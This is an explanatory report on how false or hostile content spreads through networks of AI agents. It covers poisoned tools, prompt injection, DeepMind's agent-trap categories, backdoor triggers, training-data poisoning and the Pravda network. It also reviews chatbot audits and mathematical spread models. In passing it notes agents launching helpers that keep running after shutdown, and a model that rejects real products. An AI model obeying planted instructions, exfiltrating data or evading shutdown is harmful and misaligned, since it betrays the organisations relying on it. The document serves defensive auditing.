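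The attacker either contributes a routine-looking update to one tool or breaks into the server. The tool still returns the data that agents expect, so nothing appears broken, but its responses now also contain instructions. These might tell an agent to copy its working information to an outside address, change a number slightly, or call a second tool that completes the attack. Some agents follow the instructions, while others include them in summaries for a colleague's or business partner's agent. In this account, agents at dozens of organisations that do no business together are following the instructions within hours.

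Each organisation would see only a small oddity in its own systems. A map would help by listing the tool as an input that the volunteers, and anyone whose updates they accept, can write to. It would also mark sending out private information as irreversible, since nobody can make the recipient forget it.

The speed of the spread is the least certain part of the example. Instructions must survive each summary to reach the next organisation, and Reid and colleagues elsewhere recommend rephrasing messages between agents because it can disrupt the spread of instructions. The example and the recommendation are compatible, since a summariser may keep an instruction or drop it, but the example includes no estimate of how often each happens.

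An attacker could also leave out the instructions and use a persuasion attack instead. In another of their hypothetical cases, a purchasing agent finds a product-comparison tool in a public directory, and the tool skews its comparisons.

AI may also write the tools that agents use. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute showing that, among servers that offer tools to agents, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. When a coding agent wrote the tool, anything that agent read while writing it is another possible entry point for attackers.

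### Six kinds of agent trap

The tiers and routes describe how systems connect. Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify "agent traps" by the part of an agent's operation that each one targets. An agent trap is content that someone places in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit the agents that read it. The paper doesn't discuss mapping, but each of its six categories suggests something to record on a map.

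| Category | Target | Example | What to record on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands in parts of a page that people can't see | Everything the agent processes, including hidden text and image data |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Authoritative wording that tilts a summary | Sources whose authors gain from the decision |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False documents in a knowledge base | Who can add to the memory or knowledge base |
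| Behavioural control | Actions | An email that makes an agent send out private data | The agent's tools and permissions |
| Systemic | The joint behaviour of many agents | A fabricated financial report that sets off widespread selling | Sources that many agents read |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Output that tires reviewers into approving too readily | Who approves actions, and what the agent shows them |

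Franklin and colleagues cite a test of content injection on 280 web pages, in which hidden instructions altered 15% to 29% of the summaries, depending on the model. They describe attacks on the human overseer as largely unexplored. The Decoder calls systemic traps probably the most dangerous category, but the paper doesn't rank the categories.

### Traps that work on many agents at once

In a systemic trap, each agent can behave sensibly by its own standards and still contribute to a bad result.

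**Congestion traps** make many agents seek the same limited resource at once. Suppose a hundred purchasing agents read a notice that a foundry can take 20 more orders at a low price. They all drop their current suppliers and apply, and 80 of them end up with no castings. This can happen even if the notice is true, because the harm comes from many agents reacting identically. Franklin and colleagues consider identical reactions more likely when agents have similar models, training data and goals. On a map, the warning sign is one source with lines to many decisions.

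In an **interdependence cascade**, one agent's action changes a price or some other shared condition, and the next agent's reaction makes the change bigger. In the 2010 flash crash, a large automated sell order led high-frequency trading programs to pass the same holdings rapidly among themselves. As buyers withdrew, the programs reacted to the resulting prices and volumes, which made prices fall further. Reid and colleagues imagine a slower version in which household agents all switch to the cheapest energy supplier. The supplier raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next one, which does the same.

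Franklin and colleagues expect networks of agents to behave like financial networks, which absorb small shocks but can spread a shock widely once it passes a threshold. If so, an assessor who sends a small false signal through a test system and sees it fade can't conclude that a larger one would fade too.

**Compositional fragment traps** split a harmful instruction into pieces that each look harmless. An attacker might scatter them across a web page, an email and a calendar note. Filters that check each source separately would miss the instruction, because it becomes complete only when cooperating agents combine what they have read. An assessor should therefore mark where inputs come together.

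Franklin and colleagues call this trap "more hypothetical". The evidence they cite comes from models in which someone had already planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts only when several triggers appear together. An outsider who can only publish a web page doesn't have that advantage, so these experiments show that splitting a trigger can work but give little evidence of how easily it would work on an untampered model.

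Their other two systemic traps distort markets and votes. In a tacit collusion trap, the attacker plants a public signal, such as a manipulated demand index, that competing pricing agents can use to raise prices together without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues report that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate, so the case supports the idea that pricing agents can collude tacitly. It doesn't show that an attacker can cause this, because nobody had planted a signal.

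In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many people. Researchers have shown that fake drivers can feed false traffic data to navigation apps and steer real drivers into a jam. A map of how the systems connect should therefore mark a reputation score as open to outsiders if it is easy to register another identity, even when every rating comes from a registered account.

### How the map goes wrong

**Hidden common suppliers** make a system look better protected than it is. The pump maker might buy a second risk score to check the first without knowing that both ratings firms use the same news summariser, so its map would wrongly show two independent sources. Models can be shared in the same way. Reid and colleagues expect companies that deal with each other to rely on the same few commercial models, and an owner can't see this unless the shared agreement requires disclosure. ASD (2026) recommends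 validating third-party tools, integrations and dependencies before deployment. If a supplier won't reveal its sources, the assessor should mark them "unknown" on the map and not count that supplier as independent.

**Undocumented agents** can arrive from outside. A company may build a help service for human customers and classify it under singular governance, but a customer can send an AI browser to it. The system then includes an agent that the company doesn't govern and may not be able to detect. Reid and colleagues point out that even a separate entrance for agents wouldn't solve this, because an undeclared agent could still use the one meant for people.

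Other undocumented agents are the company's own. Software suppliers add agents to office products, and employees may start using them without anyone updating the map. An agent may also launch helpers that keep running after someone shuts it down. If agents borrow employees' passwords or share an account, the assessor can't tell from the access logs which actions the agents took. If every running agent has its own identity and a named owner, the assessor can compare the map with the logs and investigate any activity that doesn't match.

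**Sources can change after the map is finished.** Security researchers found that Moltbook let people edit any existing post without logging in, so a post could become malicious after someone had checked it. Agents can also add connections while they run. In a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, a prompt injection made an agent set up a new chat connection, which would be missing from any earlier map, and accept messages from the attacker's bot. Restricting an agent to an approved list of services makes such additions harder, and dating each map entry shows which ones need checking again.

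Franklin and colleagues describe "dynamic cloaking", in which a website detects AI agents and sends them a page that looks like the public one but contains hidden instructions. An assessor who opens the same address in an ordinary browser will find nothing wrong. The company therefore needs to save what its agent received, since visiting the page again may not reproduce it.

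## Checking how much planted web content reaches AI systems

A map shows that an outsider's web page could influence a decision. To find out how often that happens, an assessor has to ask the system questions and count the failures. Researchers have tested chatbots and AI agents this way many times since early 2025 and found failure rates from zero to more than three-quarters. Much of that variation comes from what they asked and what they counted as a failure, so an assessor should know how a rate was measured before relying on it.

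### Training and retrieval

A web page can reach a language model through training data or through retrieval. Training data is the text a developer uses to set the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its answers. In retrieval, a finished model searches the web and reads pages while it answers.

To influence a model through its training data, an attacker needs a crawler to save the page, the developer's filters to keep it, and enough similar text to shift the model's weights. The attacker then has to wait for the next model. The effect lasts as long as people use that model, and blocking the website afterwards does not undo it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, says the only fix is a full retraining, which is very expensive.

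For a planted page to influence an AI system through retrieval, a search engine has to list the page for the right question, the system has to open it, and the model has to use it. This can work within weeks. It stops when someone blocks the site or takes the page down, although decisions already made may stand, as they did in Harrow's case.

How much text an attacker must plant in training data depends on whether the aim is to break the model or to shift its opinions. DFRLab cites an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that 250 malicious documents could compromise a model with 13 billion parameters. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave a model of the same size extra training on ordinary news articles that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 articles,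 it answered more favourably about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Random Chinese web text also made its answers more favourable, but less strongly.

Waight and colleagues also searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, and matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, to state-coordinated news. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site. This is a problem for filters based on web addresses, which miss text that other sites have copied. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) used such a filter to exclude sites under EU sanctions from a multilingual model's training data.

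Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests on newer models and found that they still describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, according to the AI Incident Database. It put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Researchers suspect that the articles are meant for machines to read. The American Sunlight Project, which monitors disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that large language models will absorb it. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives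 "we can actually change worldwide AI".

In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested whether chatbots repeat the Moscow-based network's false claims. Working for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, they asked ten chatbots about 15 of the network's false stories. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of answers. According to The Decoder's breakdown, they debunked the claims in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%.

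A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, in four separate sessions per chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim.

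Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of withholding its full questions and scoring rules, choosing obscure questions designed to slip past safety filters, and confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunks, so any confusion must lie in how it sorted individual answers, which outsiders couldn't check without the full questions and scoring rules. Alyukov and colleagues' own sample contains only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so a single question could move the overall rate by almost eight percentage points.

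They blame data voids, questions on which few reliable pages exist. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the 34 Pravda citations, the questions matching obscure stories produced the other 20, and those about widely debunked claims produced none.

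This is good evidence that thin coverage lets Pravda pages reach AI systems, but weaker evidence against manipulation, because an attacker can fill a gap in coverage on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely here, since the network translates pro-Kremlin news in bulk instead of concentrating on neglected topics. A defender has to deal with the page whether or not the gap was targeted. The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy, because publishing reliable information can fill a gap before an attacker does.

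Neither audit could reveal much about training. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, held 37 articles from the Pravda network in November 2024, according to DFRLab. A year later it held about 40,000 in English. A developer may still discard archived pages. When DFRLab gave an older Meta model the opening of an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, the model completed it almost word for word. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most Pravda articles are newer than that model, so DFRLab's prediction that they will skew future answers remains untested.

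### Newer audits of chatbots

Later audits mostly produced figures between the two disputed ones. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), published for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, tested four chatbots with 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. According to The Insider, 18% of all answers, and 11% of answers to neutrally worded questions, cited Russian state sources or sites tied to Russian intelligence or disinformation. An answer can cite such a site to reject it, so these figures don't measure how often the chatbots agreed with the sites.

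In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published results from testing five AI models on 50 lurid claims from a fake human rights group under EU sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected them. Some of the models were old, and OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a since-retired model that only developers could use.

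NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the best recent evidence on the chatbots people use. NPR and NewsGuard asked six major chatbots a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. An answer counted as a debunk only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct, and about three-quarters of the answers met that standard. The chatbots failed outright less often than the first page of ordinary search results, although the AI summaries above those results did worse.

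| Audit | Questions | Systems | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories | 10 chatbots | Answers that repeated the claim | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions | 4 chatbots | Answers that supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 questions | 4 chatbots | Answers that cited Russian state-linked sources | 18% |
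| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims | 5 models | Answers that endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions | 6 chatbots | Answers that fell short of a full debunk | About 25% |

The table shouldn't be read as a trend, because the last row has the strictest rule and counts as failures some answers that would have passed in the second row. For example, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, then noted in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A patient person might read that far, but a program that passes on only one line, like Harrow's news summariser, would probably drop the warning.

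### Planting pages to measure the effect

All five audits used claims that others had already spread, so they can't isolate the effect of a single new page. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested that effect in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless claims about which the web had almost nothing, such as that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one page for each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

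The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Where the page was hosted made the most difference. Pages on an established site appeared in 56% of answers, and pages on new sites that Google had indexed appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that search engines had to discover unaided never appeared. Claims tied to recent news appeared most often, and conspiracy theories least often. The user's tone and choice of model made no large difference. Only 27% of the answers that used the planted content carried a warning, though warnings were more common when the question was sceptical.

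Counting a claim as having "appeared" is generous, since the count includes seven bare links. But the attack was also modest, with only one page per claim. The experiment assumes that someone has already prompted the user to ask about the invented claim, which may be the hardest step for an attacker in practice. Attackers can skip this step with automated systems such as a ratings firm's software, which looks up every supplier on a schedule. A small foundry like Harrow is also close to a data void, so a single notice could make up much of what a search returns.

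Getting an AI system to find a page with planted content seems harder than getting it to use the page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), researchers added false text to the search results of Co-STORM, a program that researches a topic and writes a report. Co-STORM found the altered page for 60.6% of queries and added it to its notes every time. The planted content reached the report for 30.7% of queries. OmniThink, a similar program that keeps only the most relevant passages, was more resistant but still cited the page in at least 46% of the cases where it found it.

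### Poisoned search results and invented citation trails

In the April 2026 experiments in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, researchers at Imperial College London controlled what the agents' tools returned, so they did not have to find a way to get false content to the agents. In the first test, five agents judged whether claims were true after reading ten passages, of which the researchers had falsified one, three or five.

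The agents reached the wrong verdict 7.9% of the time with no false passages, 40.2% with one false passage in ten, 55.8% with three, and 57.9% with five, so most of the increase came from the first. Text in the style of a neutral news report misled the agents more often than formal academic prose or rumour did. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would therefore miss passages written in the most effective style.

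The second test used a real network of 9,878 academic papers, to which the researchers added fake papers that cited each other in a loop. An agent that followed these citations could use up its limited number of steps going around the loop. The entry rate is the share of runs in which the agent reached a fake paper, whether or not it accepted the paper's claims.

The researchers later repeated both tests on newer models, with about 100 cases each. The newer citation test used loops of only one length, so the comparison with the earlier test is approximate.

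| Older model, then newer model | Wrong verdicts, half the passages false | Entry rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5.2 | 58.0%, then 39.1% | 94.6%, then 51.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2%, then 26.3% | 25.3%, then 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5, then Qwen3.5 | 76.2%, then 46.5% | 96.1%, then 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.2%, then 52.4% | 74.7%, then 71.4% |
| Llama-3 (older only) | 55.3% | 5.6% |
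| Kimi-K2.5 (newer only) | 48.1% | 83.9% |

Llama-3 hardly used its tools, which makes it look by far the safest model on citation trails. It both opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. Low tool use by the older Claude may also explain why the newer one appears worse. When the older model did follow references, it entered the trap 50.9% of the time, close to the newer model's 58.0%. The newer model also escaped sooner, losing about 19% of its steps to fake papers, compared with about half for the older one.

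Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, doctored search results to try to make 13 models recommend an unfamiliar product or service. The success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden commands almost never worked, but a fake institution backed by a review and a forum post that cited it worked 37% of the time on average.

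Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% here and 26.3% in the Imperial test. Recommending an unknown brand is a different task from judging a claim when half the evidence is false, so no single score describes how easily a model is fooled.

Low rates need the same scrutiny as Llama-3's. Only 0.8% of the attacks in the main test succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini, but it searched little and seemed to rely on what it had learned in training. When Chen and colleagues asked it about add-ons for AI agents, it recommended a fabricated one in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all ten fakes, but it also failed to give a useful answer in all ten cases with clean search results, often denying that a real product existed. A purchasing agent that behaved this way would reject real suppliers along with fake ones.

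### When the source is another AI system

AI wrote some of the pages that AI systems retrieve. xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its AI, in late October 2025. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by *The Guardian* in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia on the Iranian government's links to a telecoms company and on the historian Richard Evans. The Verge reported that AI products from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity also cited Grokipedia, as quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia*.

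Grokipedia accounted for an estimated 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, or at most one in 5,000, according to Storyboard18. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI answers then began recommending the site less often around the end of January 2026. However, an average over all citations can hide a much higher share on obscure subjects, where a planted claim is most likely to succeed.

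Suppose a false claim about Harrow starts in a forum post. An AI-written encyclopedia repeats it, and a chatbot then cites the encyclopedia. Anyone who checks the citation will find the claim in the article. A rule that blocks the forum has no effect, because the forum's address isn't in the answer. If a second chatbot cites the same article, both chatbots' claims trace back to the same post. Citation counts don't measure how often this happens, because they include accurate articles as well as false ones.

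### Auditing one's own system

A company can use these methods to audit its own agents, starting with questions grouped by how well the web covers them. For example, a ratings firm could choose questions about large manufacturers, small foundries, and suppliers with news from the past few days. An average over all three groups would hide the weak ones. Each group needs both true and false claims, so that the audit catches a system that rejects everything, and each claim needs a neutral and a leading version.

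The false pages should stay off the public web, where other companies' systems might read them. Chen and colleagues inserted theirs into saved search results, which also lets researchers run the same case with and without the planted page.

For every run, the auditor should record the pages retrieved, the pages cited, the answer, any warning, and the decision that followed. Citations alone are not enough because they don't reveal the complete retrieval process, as Żatuchin (2026) notes in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*. They also may not support the answer. Research reported by NPR found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) assess both how credible a chat assistant's sources are and whether its answers are based on them. If a cited page is AI-written, the auditor should look for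 that page's own sources and mark the origin "unknown" if there are none.

The auditor can use these records to calculate a separate rate for each step. Suppose the auditor runs 200 tests with a planted page available. The system retrieves the page in 120, uses it in 60, and makes a different decision in 15. The overall attack success rate is 7.5%, but among the runs that retrieved the page it is 12.5%. The second rate is the better guide to what would happen if an attacker planted the page on a more visible website.

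**Repeating a question** several times in a day measures the randomness in a chatbot's answers, which can be large. In the tests by Alyukov and colleagues, pairs of Gemini sessions differed in whether they supported a false claim on 17% of questions. Repeating the audit every few months catches changes by the supplier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots which had often declined news questions in 2024 answered all of NewsGuard's a year later, and that Gemini's share of false answers rose from 7% to 17%.

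Some test questions should stay secret, even from the supplier. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches that had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. That fixed those searches, but they can no longer be used to test whether the product has improved.

An auditor usually learns more by asking new questions than by repeating old ones, because some topics are much easier to exploit than others. Even if 30 different questions produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

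## Calculating how far a false claim will spread

A company that has mapped its connections and audited its systems knows roughly how many other systems read each system's output and how often a system accepts a planted claim. Multiplying these two numbers gives a first estimate of how far a false claim will spread. The estimate is crude because it ignores what systems infer from one another's decisions and assumes that a system either repeats a claim or drops it. Two older models, one from economics and one from the social sciences, help with those cases.

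### An estimate from two numbers

Suppose each system has k readers, and each reader accepts and repeats the claim with probability p. Each system that repeats the claim then leads an average of R = k × p others to repeat it. Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects.

With four readers and p = 0.2, R is 0.8. The first system to accept the claim (the seed) leads to 0.8 further acceptances on average. Those lead to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, then 0.51, and so on. The average total, including the seed, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) whenever R is below 1. Here that is 1/0.2, or five systems.

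If p rises to 0.3, R becomes 1.2 and each round is larger on average than the one before. The formula 1/(1 − R) no longer applies, and the average total after ten rounds would be 32 systems. Growth is still far from certain, because all four of the seed's readers reject the claim 24% of the time, and about 60% of seeds eventually die out without any defence.

The average spread is also a poor guide to a typical case when each convinced agent convinces fewer than one other on average. With p = 0.2, 41% of seeds convince nobody, so the average of five combines many failures with a few long spreads. Transmission between AI agents can be just as uneven. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 53% of infected agents infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions.

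A small audit may not show whether R is above or below 1. If a planted claim succeeds in 20 of 100 test runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. With four readers, R would then lie between about 0.5 and 1.2, a range consistent with anything from an average of two affected systems to open-ended growth.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

Mathematicians call this calculation a Galton–Watson branching process. *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (2026) uses it for the early spread of a rumour, when almost nobody has heard it and spreaders rarely meet one another. It assumes that:

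- every system has the same k and p, and neither changes from round to round;
- readers decide independently of each other;
- no two systems share a reader, and new readers never run out;
- hearing the claim from several sources has no extra effect.

Readers that use the same language model probably don't decide independently. In the extreme case, a system's four readers all accept the claim or all reject it. R is still 1.2 when p is 0.3, but about 88% of seeds now die out instead of 60%, and the rest spread faster at the start. Testing is therefore less reassuring, because ten test seeds would all die out more than a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1% for independent readers.

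Different kinds of system can also sustain a spread together that neither could sustain alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example with two classes of agent, A and B. A compromised agent in class A compromises 0.75 others in its own class and 0.40 in class B. One in class B compromises 0.45 others in its own class and 0.55 in class A. Each class looks safe when tested separately, because its own R is below 1. Together they have an R of 1.09, so the number of newly compromised agents eventually grows by 9% each round. (This R is the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two table of these numbers.) If the two classes belong to different companies, each company could test its own agents thoroughly and still miss the problem.

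The effect of repetition is easier to measure. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents running a small open model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, then asked whether they would share it too. The agents shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had, although the fraction was the same. The content mattered most for agents that followed few accounts. When one of three accounts had shared a post about gun rights, agents had an 82% chance of sharing it too, while the chance for each of the other three posts was at most 23%.

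Baumann and Starnini then simulated networks of 1,000 such agents. Predictions that averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts usually overestimated the spread. Their errors were largest in networks where a few agents had very many contacts, averaging 17 to 38 percentage points in the final share of agents reached. Predictions that took each agent's number of contacts into account matched the simulations closely, as expected, since the simulated agents had no memory and knew only the post and the two counts. Because averaging can cause such large errors, an auditor should measure p with as many sources as the system normally reads, and vary how many of them repeat the claim.

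An assessor with a complete map can follow the actual connections instead of using the average k. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) does this for teams of AI agents, using message logs to identify which agents read which. In Harrow's case, suppose the summariser repeats a false notice half the time and, when it does, the resulting score crosses the cut-off 80% of the time. The pump maker and the lender then each act against Harrow with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The expected number of harmful decisions is 0.8, but the actual number is always zero or two because both companies read the same score.

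### Why careful readers can follow an early mistake

Copying can spread an error even when every reader is rational and has useful information of its own. Two economics papers from 1992 explain how.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A.

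The second person can work out what the first person's tip was. That tip cancels out their own, so they rely on the 51% and also choose A. The third person learns nothing from this, because the second would have chosen A with either tip. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, and so is everyone after them. All 100 people choose A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone else.

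Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculate how often a sequence of decisions settles on the wrong choice. In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability *a*, sees all the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them, and tosses a coin if the evidence is balanced.

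If the first two people adopt, the third does so whatever their own signal, because the two decisions together are stronger evidence than one bad signal. The first adopter must have had a good signal, and the second either had a good signal too or had a bad one and tossed a coin. From then on, nobody's decision reveals anything about their signal, so the sequence cannot correct itself. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. "Herd" is a clearer word for it here, because a cascade in the general sense does not require people to disregard their own information.

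In a long sequence, the chance of a wrong herd is

(1 − a)(2 − a) ÷ 2(1 − a + a²).

If signals are right 80% of the time, this comes to 0.24 ÷ 1.68, or about 14%. A single reader relying on its own signal would be wrong 20% of the time, so a herd of thousands does only slightly better. A majority vote among three independent readers would be wrong about 10% of the time.

An attacker who can fool the first reader is much more likely to start a wrong herd. Suppose that reader accepts a false claim and the others don't detect the error. The second reader has a 20% chance of receiving a wrong signal, in which case it also accepts the claim. It has an 80% chance of receiving a correct signal, which balances the evidence, so it tosses a coin and accepts the claim half the time. It therefore joins the first reader 60% of the time. Otherwise the two decisions cancel out and the sequence starts again,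 with the usual 14% risk of a wrong herd. The chance of a wrong herd is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 66%.

Herds like this are also easy to break, because only the first few decisions carried any information. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public signal, even one slightly weaker than a reader's own, can make the next reader reconsider, no matter how many have already joined the herd. A prompt correction can therefore work well on decisions that people can still change. Banerjee suggests preventing herds instead, and shows that a group can be better off if the first few people decide without seeing anyone else's choice.

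The theory depends on readers learning very little from each decision. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention In Ho Lee's result that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when choices lie on a continuous scale, because small differences then reveal what each person knew. By that reasoning, sharing risk scores from 0 to 100 should be safer than sharing only "approve" or "refuse". But Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that herds can survive both continuous investment choices and visible market prices if investors can choose when to act. Publishing finer scores therefore helps readers but doesn't guarantee that they will reach the right answer.

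Much real software doesn't reason about other readers. The pump maker's agent compares a score with 35 and infers nothing about the lender. Antivirus products are a closer fit, because a competitor's verdict is a yes or no without reasons. Language models also show the predicted pattern, possibly in a stronger form. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of AI agents generally herded more than people did and corrected themselves less reliably.

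### Opinions that shift by degrees

A false claim can also have a partial effect by shifting a score. The false notice raised Harrow's score by 24 points. If another firm averaged that score equally with one from an unaffected source, its own score would rise by only 12 points, from 17 to 29, and the purchasing agent would still place its order. Averaging weakens a false claim at each step, but even a small remaining effect can push a score past a cut-off and cause a complete refusal.

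The calculation is harder when systems revise their outputs after reading each other's. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, published in 1990, describes people who average their neighbours' opinions but stay partly attached to their own. It has a fairly good record with people, and *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a description of it as the only opinion model tested in a consistent series of human experiments.

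Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply the model to AI agents that discuss a question over several rounds. After each round, agent i's new opinion is

bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| bᵢ(t) | Agent i's opinion after round t, given as a probability for each possible answer |
| sᵢ | Its opinion before the discussion |
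| γᵢ | Its stubbornness, from 0 to 1, which sets the pull of that starting opinion |
| αᵢ | Its resistance to peers, from 0 to 1, which sets how much of its current opinion it keeps |
| wᵢⱼ | The trust weight it gives to agent j (its trust weights add up to 1) |
| Σⱼ | An instruction to add up over all the agents j that it reads |

For example, an agent with γ = 1/4 and α = 2/3 forms its new opinion from one quarter of its starting opinion, one half of its current opinion and one quarter of its peers' average. Suppose it starts out certain that a claim is false, and its only peer always insists that the claim is true. Its belief in the claim rises to 25% after one round, 37.5% after two and 43.75% after three, then levels off at 50%.

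That final 50% is the agent's peer susceptibility, ψ, which is the weight that its peers' opinions have once its own stops moving. In general,

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) ÷ (1 − (1 − γ)α).

If no honest agent is stubborn (γ = 0 and ψ = 1), a single attacker that never changes its position eventually converts every agent connected to it, directly or through others. Low trust in the attacker slows this down but does not prevent it, as long as the other agents give the attacker some weight.

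### The attacker's share in three layouts

When honest agents are partly stubborn, the group's final average opinion is a weighted mix of all the agents' starting opinions. The attacker's share is the weight of its starting opinion in that mix, and it depends heavily on which agents exchange messages with each other. In a star layout, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), which don't talk to one another. In a fully connected layout, every agent reads every other agent's messages.

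The table gives the share for N agents, one of which is an attacker whose opinion never changes. The worked figures use six agents, a peer susceptibility ψ of 0.5 and a trust weight w of 0.2 for the attacker. The last column assumes the honest agents start certain that the claim is false.

| Attacker's position | Formula for the share | Share | Honest agents' final belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
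| Hub of a star | 1/N + (N − 1)ψ ÷ N | 0.58 | 50% |
| Fully connected | 1/N + (N − 1)wψ ÷ (N(1 − ψ(1 − w))) | 0.31 | 17% |
| Leaf of a star | 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) ÷ (N(1 − ψ²(1 − w))) | 0.23 | 12.5% for the hub, 6% for the other leaves |

The attacker's own opinion is one of the six in the average, so it adds 0.17 to every share. When the attacker is in the leaf position, this contribution makes up most of the total, and the honest agents have barely moved. The last column is more useful to an assessor concerned with the effect on the honest agents.

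The attacker's share at the hub doesn't depend on w because the leaves have no other agent to listen to. For the same reason, adding honest agents is an ineffective defence against a hub attacker. In a group of 100 agents that trust their peers equally, the attacker's share would be about 0.02 in a fully connected layout but still 0.51 at the hub.

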